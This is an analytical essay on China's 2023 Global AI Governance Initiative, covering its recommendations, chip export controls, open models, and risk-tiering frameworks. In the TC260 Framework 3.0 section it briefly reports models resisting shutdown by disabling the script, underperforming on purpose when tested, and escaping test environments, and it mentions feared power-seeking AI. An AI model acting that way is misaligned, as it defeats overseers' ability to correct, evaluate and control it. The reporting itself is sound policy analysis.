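# China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and its call for a UN-centred framework

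## What the Initiative says, and what it means by people-centred AI

The Global AI Governance Initiative is a short statement of principles on artificial intelligence from the Chinese government. President Xi Jinping announced it in Beijing on 18 October 2023, in his keynote speech to the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure and investment programme. It seems to have taken up only a sentence or two of the speech. In *President Xi*, a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, it comes between a promise of 100 joint laboratories and a list of cultural exchanges. The full text, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), has three introductory paragraphs and eleven recommendations.

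The Initiative is not binding. China wrote it alone and asked no other state to sign it. Its recommendations follow the words "we would like to suggest the following", and most begin "We should" without defining "we". It sets no deadline, imposes no duty to report and creates no body to check whether anyone follows it.

The text reached the United Nations within days. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador there, sent it to the Secretary-General "for your reference" in his *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, and asked him to circulate it to the General Assembly. The UN circulated it on 30 October as document A/78/565. Circulating a text at a member state's request does not mean that the Assembly has debated or adopted it. The Assembly had no agenda item on AI, so Zhang listed five related ones, from technology for development to the convention on biological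 weapons. China submitted the same text again in November 2025, this time to a UN commission, as its *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025), under a disclaimer that the views were the contributor's own.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) links the Initiative to three earlier proposals by Xi: the Global Development Initiative (2021), the Global Security Initiative (2022) and the Global Civilization Initiative (2023). These are broad statements of how China would like international affairs to run, and the AI text borrows from them. The Chinese government's *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023) had already mentioned an international mechanism for AI "with broad participation". China had also published two position papers on AI itself, one on military applications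 (2021) and one on ethics (2022). The October 2023 Initiative was new mostly in how and when it presented these ideas. ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* calls the timing striking, on the eve of Britain's AI Safety Summit and two months after Xi had proposed an AI study group for the BRICS countries. The United States also introduced new limits on advanced chips for China that October.

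### The eleven recommendations

China's text leaves them unnumbered. In order, they are:

1. People-centred AI: raise human wellbeing, keep society secure, respect humanity's rights and interests.
2. Sovereignty: obey other countries' laws when supplying them with AI, and do not use it to interfere in their affairs.
3. AI for good: respect international law and common values, fight malicious use, be prudent with military AI.
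4. Equal rights for all countries to develop and use AI, without exclusive blocs or supply barriers.
5. Testing by level of risk, tiered and category-based management, and human control.
6. Laws to protect personal privacy and data.
7. Fairness: no bias by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender.
8. Ethics first: guidelines, ethics review and accountability.
9. Wide participation and decisions by consensus, with respect for national differences.
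10. Technology for governing AI, including AI that guards against the risks of AI.
11. More voice and more help for developing countries, and talks within the UN framework on an international institution.

Where the English text has "security", the Chinese has *anquan* (安全), which covers both safety from accidents and security against threats. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point out that the word often blurs the extreme risks that "AI safety" suggests elsewhere with much broader concerns, from cybersecurity to the control of politically sensitive content. Official English translations vary. The 2022 ethics paper calls for AI to be "safe, reliable, controllable", while the Initiative calls for it to be "secure, reliable, controllable", and its English version never uses the word "safety".

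Inside China, "security" covers a wide range of risks. Alex Colville, in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), describes March 2025 standards that list 31 main risks for developers to guard against. Violations of "core socialist values" top the list, including "undermining national unity and social stability". Developers must test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions and update the bank every month. Colville concludes that political security is the top priority. Sheehan and Singer agree that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules, but they also find that officials are paying more attention to weapons and loss of control. So a Chinese official who reads "security" in the Initiative may well be thinking of a runaway system, a hacker or the stability of the political order, and readers cannot tell from the text which is meant.

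### Whose wellbeing, and on what condition

The first recommendation is the people-centred principle, which is set out in one sentence. The goal is "increasing the wellbeing of humanity", and the conditions, which the English text calls a premise, are "ensuring social security" and "respecting the rights and interests of humanity". The beneficiary is humanity as a whole and, at the end of the sentence, "human civilization".

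"Social security" here means the security of society, not pensions and sick pay. The Chinese text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, has 社会安全, which again uses the word *anquan*; welfare would be 社会保障. Half of the condition on people-centred AI is therefore about security, and some Chinese commentators treat that half as essential. In *Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance* (2024), a collection of short essays on the Initiative, Li Yan, a researcher at a Beijing institute for international relations, argues that people-centred AI is inseparable from preventing risk, and that preventing risk is a matter of *anquan*.

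"Rights and interests" translates *quanyi* (权益), a common term in Chinese law that covers the interests of consumers or shareholders as well as basic freedoms. The Chinese term for human rights, *renquan* (人权), does not appear in the Initiative, and the English text does not contain "human rights" either. It uses the word "rights" four times, but never for the rights of an individual. Two uses refer to the equal rights of countries, one to the rights and interests of humanity, and one to the "legitimate rights and interests of various groups".

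The third recommendation, AI for good, covers human rights only indirectly. It asks for AI that respects "the relevant international laws" and fits "humanity's common values of peace, development, equity, justice, democracy, and freedom". International law includes human rights treaties, but only as far as a given state has accepted them. China signed the main treaty on civil and political rights, which protects privacy and free expression, in 1998 and has never ratified it. The recommendation doesn't define democracy or freedom, but a white paper China's State Council Information Office published the month before suggests how Beijing understands these values. *A Global Community of Shared Future* (2023) rejects "universal values" as something that a handful of Western countries define. It speaks of democracy "in international relations", meaning that all countries should have a say in world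 affairs, which a government can support regardless of how it handles elections at home.

### The comparison with the OECD

An obvious comparison for the Initiative is the set of AI principles, also non-binding, that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich economies, adopted in 2019. China did not sign up to them, as The Japan Times (2019) noted on 8 June that year, but a day later China was among the G20 (2019) countries that backed a set of principles taken from them. The G20 version preserves the OECD wording in force when China wrote the Initiative. Under the heading "Human-centered values and fairness", those who build and run AI should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values", including freedom, dignity, autonomy, privacy and internationally recognised labour rights. People harmed by a system should receive enough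 information to challenge its outcome. The current text, in OECD's *AI principles*, updated in 2024, is more explicit, naming "autonomy of individuals" and freedom of expression.

The Initiative and the OECD text overlap more than their reputations suggest. Both cover privacy, discrimination, accountability and human control. But the OECD text gives people rights that the maker of an AI system should respect, and some means of objecting. For individuals, the Initiative says only that "we" should protect their privacy and personal data and safeguard the legitimate interests of the groups they belong to. The OECD text also treats security mainly as a quality an AI system should have, whereas the Initiative makes the security of society a condition for developing AI at all.

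China accepts the term "human rights" in texts that need other states' agreement, but the Initiative, which it wrote alone, does not use it. The term appears in the G20 principles and in the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), a resolution that China itself put forward and that says "human rights and fundamental freedoms" must be respected.

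### Privacy, fairness and ethics

The sixth, seventh and eighth recommendations come closest to protecting individuals. The sixth calls on states to "gradually establish and improve" laws that secure personal privacy and data, and opposes theft, leaking and other "illegal collection and use of personal information". The seventh is that everyone should avoid bias and discrimination at every stage, from collecting data to applying the product. The eighth calls for ethical guidelines, a system of ethics review, accountability mechanisms, and clear "responsibilities and power boundaries" for those who work with AI.

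Much of this comes almost word for word from the Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022). The older paper is in some ways stronger. It addresses governments explicitly ("Governments should prohibit…") and calls for several things that individuals could have used but the Initiative omits: a better way for people to withdraw consent to the use of their data, compensation measures, and a guarantee of the public's "rights of knowledge and meaningful participation". Some of these may have been left out for brevity, since the Initiative covers far more ground.

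### A city-wide face recognition system

Suppose a city government wants cameras at every station and junction, matching the faces of passers-by against a police list. Would that be people-centred?

The fairness clause would restrict the city most. Setting the system to pick out members of one ethnic group or religion would plainly violate the seventh recommendation, which contains no exception for security. The privacy clause is weaker than it looks because its reach depends largely on the word "illegal". It counts against a company that sells the footage or an officer who looks up a former girlfriend, but not against the police if a statute lets them collect faces. The ethics clause calls for someone to review the plan and set the limits of each office's power, but it doesn't specify who the reviewer is or whether the city has to act on the review.

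The first recommendation, however, starts from the premise of "ensuring social security", which on any reading includes catching fugitives and preventing attacks. The ninth adds "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries", which makes it hard for an outsider to object. Under the second, a foreign firm that supplies the cameras should follow the law of the country that buys them.

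The Initiative provides no test for weighing these things against each other. Human rights law also allows states to limit privacy for public safety, but the measure must be necessary and the intrusion proportionate to the gain. The Initiative mentions neither requirement. The General Assembly came closer to a rule in March 2024, when it adopted, without a vote, a resolution led by the United States. According to UN News (2024), the resolution called on states to stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". That would not automatically ban our city's cameras, but someone would at least have to consider whether they can be operated in compliance with that law.

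Under the Initiative, the state that owns the cameras decides. Lang Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, another contributor to the 2024 essays, says that how each country sets its AI policy is a matter for its sovereign jurisdiction.

China's later domestic rules show what this looks like in practice. The Chinese government's *Security Management Measures for the Application of Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) require informed consent, impact assessments, and local filing by those who hold large volumes of face data, and include some outright prohibitions. These are real constraints, more specific than anything in the Initiative. But the internet regulator and the police ministry issued the rules jointly, and their subordinate authorities enforce them, even though the police are among the most likely users of the technology. According to a note in the English edition, the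 Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications*, research and AI model training appear to be exempt. China's State Council issued separate regulations for public security cameras, in force since April 2025, with both public safety and privacy as aims.

### Collective interests and individual rights

Critics expect the balance to favour the state. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, reads the Initiative and China's later AI documents as putting the state at the centre, with "sparse commitments to protecting individual rights", and sees a wide gap between their wording and China's use of algorithms to police ethnic minorities. Global Voices' *The Chinese lesson on the human rights approach to AI* (2026) describes the combined use of face recognition, location data and online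 tracking to monitor Uyghurs in Xinjiang and prevent unrest. If that account is right, this surveillance conflicts with the fairness clause, the only clause that would have restrained our city.

Chinese scholars answer that the critics set up a false choice. In CGTN's *China takes action to promote global AI cooperation and bridge digital divides* (2024), Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies traces "people-centred" to the ancient idea of *minben*, the people as the foundation, which holds that a country should serve its people. He says AI must respect individual rights and promote collective wellbeing. The white paper of September 2023 similarly states that humanity will get through its crises only if "we align individual interests with the interests of all". Gong Xianghe, who directs a human rights institute at Southeast University in Nanjing, told the Global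 Times that other countries have long smeared the people-centred approach as a tool of social control.

The defence is partly right. Someone whom the cameras save from a stabbing has benefited as an individual, and the first recommendation does not rank security above rights. It names both as premises, joined by "and", so the claim that the Initiative puts the collective first is a little too strong as a reading of that sentence. But the defence is weaker when the two premises conflict. Lu added "individual rights" himself, since the text mentions only the rights of humanity and of groups. And *minben*, at least as he explains it, is a ruler's duty to look after the people, but it gives them no way to hold the government to that duty. A resident who thinks the cameras go too far will find nothing in the Initiative to appeal to except the judgment of the authorities who installed them.

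## Equal rights to AI, state sovereignty, and opposition to blocs and technology barriers

The Initiative offers little to a resident who objects to the cameras, but more to a government that objects to other governments' conduct. The second and fourth recommendations deal with relations between states and contain five claims, four of them in a single paragraph. A country could accept some and reject the rest, so it helps to distinguish them first.

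### What each clause commits anyone to

Under the sovereignty clause in the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, those who provide AI to other countries should "strictly abide by their laws". This means a supplier should follow a country's laws whether they require censorship or forbid it. The clause also opposes using AI "for the purposes of manipulating public opinion", spreading disinformation or intervening in another country's affairs.

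The equality clause calls for "equal rights to develop and use AI" for every country, regardless of size or social system. This could mean only that nobody may forbid a country to build or run AI systems, or it could mean that a country is also entitled to what it needs to do so. The eleventh recommendation suggests the broader reading by adding "equal opportunities", but neither passage identifies who must provide what countries need.

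The Initiative's clause on blocs opposes drawing ideological lines and "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". Because of the words "to obstruct", a group that admits only some countries breaches the clause only if its purpose is to hold others back, which is hard to prove.

The supply-chain clause opposes barriers and disruption "through technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". In UN debates, "unilateral coercive measures" usually means sanctions a state imposes without the Security Council's approval. A control that several governments agree on is not strictly unilateral, but the bloc clause may apply to it.

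The open-source clause calls on everyone to share their knowledge of AI and to release the technology publicly "under open-source terms". It makes no exception for dangerous systems, even though nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it, and the third recommendation warns of terrorists and criminals misusing AI.

### American chip controls, 2023 to 2026

The day before Xi's speech, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls on advanced chips. International Business Times noted the timing that week and named two affected Nvidia chips, the A800 and the H800. The timing doesn't prove that Beijing wrote the Initiative in reply to the new rules, since its eleven recommendations would have taken more than a day to draft. But the original controls dated from 7 October 2022, so Chinese officials had already had a year to object to them.

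The 2022 rules restricted a chip only if it combined high computing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 with slower links and continued selling to China. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, explains how the update closed this gap. The update dropped the link-speed test and required a licence for chips that exceeded either the existing performance threshold or a new one for "performance density", roughly a chip's computing power per unit of area. For chips just below the line, exporters had to notify the government, which had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. Chips for consumer products were exempt.

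Officials would review licence applications for China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo with a presumption of denial. The licence requirement also applied to Chinese companies abroad, so a firm in Shanghai could not avoid it by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore. Further rules covered more types of chipmaking equipment and put 13 Chinese entities on a trade blacklist.

Washington's main stated reason was military. Advanced AI could make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and could support electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, spoke of a "clear focus on military applications" and of China's "military-civil fusion", its policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. The bureau also mentioned facial recognition systems that support human rights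 abuses.

Since then the United States has both tightened and loosened its export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. Exporters must show that American customers will not face delays, that an independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips, and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American users receive.

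US guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries still need licences for advanced chips, which the withdrawal of a broader Biden-era rule had left unclear, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). In the guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) let legitimate data centres keep using the chips they already had "until further notice".

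On 16 November the Commerce Department went further and required licences for advanced chips sold to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the department cited a high risk of illegal diversion to China. The rule took effect three days later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

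The US has also begun to restrict access to AI models themselves. Tao and Sun (2026), in *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN*, cite a Reuters report that on 12 June the US administration moved to block non-US residents from the most advanced models of the American company Anthropic, on national security grounds. Anthropic then abruptly suspended access to them worldwide.

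### From equal rights to the wrongness of export controls

The Initiative lists its principles without arguing for them. The case against export controls that they suggest goes roughly like this:

1. Every country has an equal right to develop and use AI.
2. Developing advanced AI takes large numbers of advanced chips, which few countries can make.
3. If a country has a right to do something, others wrong it when they deliberately keep it from getting what it needs.
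4. US export controls deliberately keep China from getting advanced chips.
5. So US export controls wrong China.

The security objection is aimed at premise 3. A country's right to develop AI does not oblige others to sell it chips that have military uses. A householder has a right to build a shed, but a neighbour who makes bricks does no wrong by refusing to sell him any, especially if she suspects he will keep weapons in it. A refusal to sell breaches the equality clause only if the clause entitles countries to the materials for building AI, rather than just to be left alone to build it. On that reading, nearly every government with an arms industry is in breach, because nearly all restrict exports of military technology.

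The equality clause has more force against the American rules than against a plain refusal to sell, because the rules also restrict trade between other countries and China. They require chip factories in other countries to get a US licence before supplying certain Chinese firms, and since November they have burdened buyers in Brazil and Indonesia because of what someone else might do with the chips. Chinese officials call this "long-arm jurisdiction". Washington would answer that the rules apply to foreign products made with American technology. The clause has most force for third countries whose own armed forces are not the stated worry.

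China's reply to the security objection is that Washington overstretches the concept of national security. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, repeated this on 17 November in response to the new rule, and Xi had made the same complaint in July (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*). The complaint implies that Beijing accepts some restrictions on security grounds and disputes only where they should stop. The Initiative doesn't settle that dispute, because neither its equality clause nor its supply-chain clause mentions a security exception.

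The best evidence for China's side comes from the US government's own stated aims. In 2023 American officials spoke mostly of weapons and intelligence. The January 2026 rule adds the aim of maintaining US "technological superiority", and its conditions are meant to keep the buyer's country from overtaking the United States in advanced computing. This aim is broader than the one Raimondo gave, and it is very hard to reconcile with an equal right to develop AI unless that right is read in the narrowest way. That holds even if, as an American official could argue, staying ahead is the whole point of military policy and the military and economic races in AI are hard to separate.

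Premise 2 is getting weaker for China. *The Inversion*, a May 2026 issue of the newsletter China AI Dispatch, puts Chinese-made chips at 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, up from almost nothing a few years earlier. Nvidia's share had fallen from roughly 95% at its peak to about 55%. In April the Chinese developer DeepSeek announced a move to Huawei's chips. Controls may still slow down a country that can work around them, but they look less like the denial of a right. A small country without a chip industry cannot work around them.

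### Pax Silica

The bloc clause has a clearer target now than in 2023. On 12 December 2025, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica*, the United States signed a declaration with Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom to launch Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure the AI supply chain. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined later. The EU signed in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). By August the group had about two dozen members, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026). Singapore is still subject to the November chip rule despite its membership.

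That same month, the United States and nine other participants signed the San Francisco Declaration. India was among them, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* (2026). The declaration provides for five working groups to protect sensitive technologies and infrastructure and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, nonetheless accused the signers of "blockading the AI supply chain" and called them an "exclusive small circle" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026).

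The charge that Pax Silica draws ideological lines is weak, since its members include Qatar, the Emirates and Kazakhstan, none of which is a liberal democracy. The European Commission describes its aim as stronger supply chains and better coordination among "trusted allies and partners", while the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) describes a coalition meant "to compete with China". Competing with a country is not the same as obstructing it, and a government that depends on a single foreign supplier has good reason to look for others.

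More damagingly, ChinaTechNews reported in August that the State Department had prepared a letter telling the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI that they must choose between the US-led coalition and Beijing's framework. Kazakhstan had by then joined both, having signed the founding agreement of WAICO, China's new AI cooperation organisation, in July. If Washington sends such letters and acts on them, Pax Silica will come close to being the kind of bloc the Initiative opposes.

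China has since sharpened its wording. According to Tao and Sun's summary, its July 2026 position paper to a UN forum on cybersecurity holds that countries may choose their own AI technologies, products and services, and that nobody should force them to take sides. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, is suspicious of China's AI diplomacy but agrees that developing countries should not have to choose between the two powers.

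### China's own conduct

China has export controls too. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earth metals and permanent magnets to the United States, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025). The commission, which advises the US Congress and is not neutral, said the restrictions threatened American carmakers and parts of the defence industry. It traces Beijing's willingness to use such leverage to a 2010 dispute with Japan and finds that China has since built a permanent bureaucratic process for targeted controls. In August 2023, less than three months before the Initiative, China also began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. The commerce ministry cited national security.

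A Chinese official might argue that the supply-chain clause covers only the "global AI supply chain" and so excludes magnets for cars. That is fair for some of the magnets, but not very convincing for metals used in chips. Retaliation is a better defence, since the United States restricted chips first. But the clause makes no exception for retaliation, and China still reserves the right to retaliate. On 17 November 2026 its commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted with the new chip rule, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. Applied evenly, the clause counts against both governments, and if national security excuses China's controls, it can also excuse at least some of America's.

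China's limits on foreign chips are harder to classify. After Washington cleared Nvidia's H20 for export in 2025, Beijing opened a security investigation into it, which China AI Dispatch, drawing on the South China Morning Post, calls "a de facto import ban". When the United States later permitted sales of the H200, Beijing "kept the door shut". A country that declines to buy a chip does not obstruct anyone else's AI, and the July position paper claims this freedom to choose. But the refusals weaken premise 4 of the argument, because by May 2026 Chinese policy was part of what kept American chips out of China.

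China's record is strongest on the open-source clause. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Gu (2026) call it the world's largest open-source model and stress that anyone can download it. Ng and Chan add DeepSeek's V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, and note that American models are largely closed. "Open-weight" is a more exact term for most such releases, because the developer publishes the trained parameters so others can run and adapt the model, but usually keeps back the training data.

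Companies made these releases for commercial reasons. Tao and Sun quote The Guardian's description of open models and low prices as the general strategy of Chinese AI firms. The Initiative does not oblige the companies to continue. US politicians and companies, including Anthropic, also accuse Chinese developers of illicit "distillation", or training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Beijing calls the claim "groundless".

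Even so, a university in Nairobi can download Kimi K3 but not the best American models. It then needs hardware to run the model. Stored at half a byte per parameter, K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of roughly ten H200 GPUs before any is used to process queries. Countries that lack chips therefore get much less out of open models than countries with chips.

### A Chinese chatbot abroad

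Basu writes that a language model from a Chinese company "might automatically censor content embracing liberal norms such as the right to protest" wherever it runs, a problem that bears on the sovereignty clause. He cites no test or incident, but the concern is plausible because China's domestic standards have developers guard against violations of "core socialist values", and a company may not bother to train a separate model for export.

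Suppose an education ministry in a democracy buys a Chinese chatbot for its schools, and the chatbot changes the subject when a pupil asks how to organise a lawful protest. The supplier has probably broken no local law, because constitutional guarantees of free speech mostly restrain governments and few countries regulate what a chatbot must be willing to discuss. The other half of the clause opposes using AI "for the purposes of" manipulating public opinion or intervening in a country's social order. A supplier that only wanted to satisfy its regulator at home had no such purpose, even if its chatbot leaves a gap in what thousands of pupils abroad learn. To show a breach, the ministry would have to prove that somebody intended the effect abroad.

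The country's parliament could instead require school chatbots to answer such questions, or at least to disclose which subjects they avoid. Under the sovereignty clause, the supplier should then comply. If the model is open-weight, the ministry's engineers could run it themselves and try to train the refusals away, which takes skill and hardware but no permission from Beijing. This also weakens Basu's broader prediction that China would keep control over how such technology operates. His prediction fits a chatbot that runs on the supplier's servers much better.

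All of this assumes that the government objects to the chatbot's restrictions. If a ministry doesn't want its pupils to learn how to organise a protest, it can buy the chatbot as it is, and the supplier will have complied fully with the sovereignty clause.

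## Managing AI by level of risk and keeping it under human control

The Initiative's fifth recommendation covers every degree of risk, from fairly mild ones, such as a school chatbot that avoids one subject, to AI that escapes its makers' control. The English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has two sentences on this. According to the first, "we" should work towards a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", practise "agile governance" and carry out "tiered and category-based management".

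Tiers group AI systems by how much harm they could do, and categories group them by use. A program that marks exams and one that reads X-rays belong to different categories, though a regulator might put both in the same tier. Agile governance means revising the rules quickly as the technology changes, instead of waiting years for a new statute.

The second sentence is one of the few places where the Initiative specifies who should act. It calls on "R&D entities" to make AI more explainable and predictable, improve their data, "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and build systems that others can review, monitor and trace.

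The Global AI Governance Initiative's provisions on risk levels and testing could not be enforced as written. The Initiative does not specify the number of risk levels, the boundaries between them, or who would test models. It does not require developers to report a failed test and sets no penalty for releasing a model that fails one.

"Human control" is just as vague. It could mean that a person approves each action, that someone can always switch the system off, or only that someone is responsible for what it does. Nobody can approve every order from a trading program that places thousands a second, but its owner can still shut it down.

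### Terrorists, criminals and armies

The third recommendation asks countries to fight misuse of AI by "terrorists, extreme forces, and transnational organized criminal groups". It lists who might misuse AI without specifying which acts count as misuse. A lone graduate student who asks a model how to make a virus more contagious may belong to none of these groups, and neither does a government that does the same. "Extreme forces" can also be interpreted broadly. Xinjiang's 2017 regulations against extremism, for example, cover face veils and "abnormal" beards.

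The Initiative calls on all countries, "especially major countries", to adopt "a prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. This clause doesn't prohibit any weapon or require a person to make the decision to fire, so a country could build autonomous weapons while sincerely believing itself prudent. China was more specific in November 2024, when Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

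### Three versions of a safety framework

Within weeks, Chinese officials began working domestically on details the Initiative had left open. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, Gao Lin of the Cyberspace Administration of China spoke in early November 2023 to TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. He proposed that the Initiative should guide the development of standards. His other three proposals concerned international cooperation, discussions and publicity.

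Ten months later, TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), which was written to implement the Initiative, according to its introduction. It repeats the risk clause almost word for word and adds that AI systems should be registered if they serve specific industries or if their computing and reasoning capacities reach "a certain threshold", which TC260 did not specify.

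Version 1.0 divides risks into two categories. Inherent risks, such as biased algorithms, poisoned training data and invented answers, come from the technology itself. Application risks come from its use and range from cyberattacks and fraud to threats to "ideological security". TC260 uses *anquan* broadly, and even counts other countries' export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off the supply of chips.

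The list also includes two extreme risks. The first is that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design and obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. TC260's remedies are to keep sensitive data out of training and to trace how people use the system. The second, last on the list, is that AI might one day copy itself, seek power and try "to seize control from humans". TC260's technical remedy for this is emergency controls on AI in government, infrastructure and other key sectors, which would do little against a system that escaped human control outside those sectors.

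In July 2025 China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan, which brought the same ideas back to the international level. It proposes exploring tiered and category-based management, building a system for testing and evaluating risks, and sharing information about threats so that countries can respond to emergencies. It covers risk in more detail than the Initiative but is no more binding. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) places the plan in the same line of policy as the Initiative and TC260's frameworks.

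Version 2.0, released that September, was the first to name risk levels. SESEC lists five: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on where people apply a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. TC260 also added a third category of risk for wider effects on society, such as lost jobs and energy use. Sheehan and Singer report that Version 2.0 addressed loss of control by calling for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages, and for "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risk.

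TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026, keeps the three factors and has separate headings for robots and for agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. One of its five principles is to prevent loss of control. It treats this danger as current, whereas in 2024 TC260 classed uncontrollable AI as a future risk. Citing industry reports, it describes models that refused to shut down and disabled the shutdown script, models that deliberately did worse when they detected a test, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems.

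The Initiative calls for AI to be both open-source and traceable. These goals conflict because a developer can monitor what people do with a model on its own servers, but not what they do with a downloaded copy. In Version 3.0, TC260 now acknowledges that users can remove or bypass the safety mechanisms of open models, and that developers cannot repair every copy.

### Whether the frameworks bind anyone

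None of the three versions is law. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in a state television interview that version 3.0 is guidance but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies (republished in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). For a Chinese company that depends on the regulator's goodwill, this probably matters more than the word "guidance" suggests. Parts of the frameworks can also become binding rules. Sheehan and Singer note that standards for labelling AI-generated content took effect within about a year of version 1.0.

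Officials have also begun to say who should do the testing. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft version 3.0, describes a combination of company self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, admits that China still lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' safeguards.

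Work on risk thresholds is less advanced. In July 2026, nearly three years after Xi's speech, Guo Xiujing and Feng Hongrong quoted the Initiative's risk clause in an article about schools in the magazine *People's Education* and said that education urgently needed its own risk thresholds and entry standards.

### A medical chatbot and a model that knows too much biology

Suppose a hospital group launches a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. Under the three factors in version 3.0, the setting raises the risk grade because a wrong answer can injure someone, and the scale raises it too if millions of people use the chatbot. Its intelligence may not raise the grade if it only answers questions, but would if it could also renew prescriptions. Of the five levels in version 2.0, "considerable" or "major" seems about right, though another reader could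 defend a different grade. Sheehan and Singer describe the scheme as "relatively high-level", with regulators in each sector expected to adapt it.

Two of the three factors fit badly when a new frontier model, one of the most capable general models, can coach an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. Its intelligence is high, but it has no single setting, and its scale is misleading because a model with a hundred users is extremely dangerous if one of them wants to start an epidemic. A sensible official would still put it at or near the top, since TC260 calls for timely measures against risks to human survival. The official would base that grade mostly on the kind of harm the model could cause and little on the number of its users.

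The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sorts the two systems by different tests. It classifies the chatbot by its intended purpose. Software sold to help with diagnosis generally counts as a medical device that an outside body must check, and the Act then treats it as "high-risk". Its maker must manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight. A chatbot that gives only general health information mostly has to make clear that it is a machine.

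The Act's first test for frontier models is computing power. A general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, or face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's voluntary code of practice, as Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises it, developers decide whether to build, release and use a model based on whether its systemic risks, including biological weapons, are acceptable.

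The European threshold also has a weakness, because a small model trained only on biology could be dangerous and still fall well below it. The Commission can designate some general-purpose models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but only if it notices them. Still, developers can work out in advance whether they have crossed the threshold, and the resulting duties are legally binding. For a dangerous model, that predictability and legal force matter more than having five risk levels instead of four.

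### The Bletchley Declaration

Two weeks after Xi announced the Initiative, China and 28 other parties signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit. The Declaration is more specific than the Initiative about catastrophic risks. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a passage in which the signatories say that "particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI", from deliberate misuse or from failures of control. They also warn of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", express particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and say that frontier developers have an especially strong responsibility for safety.

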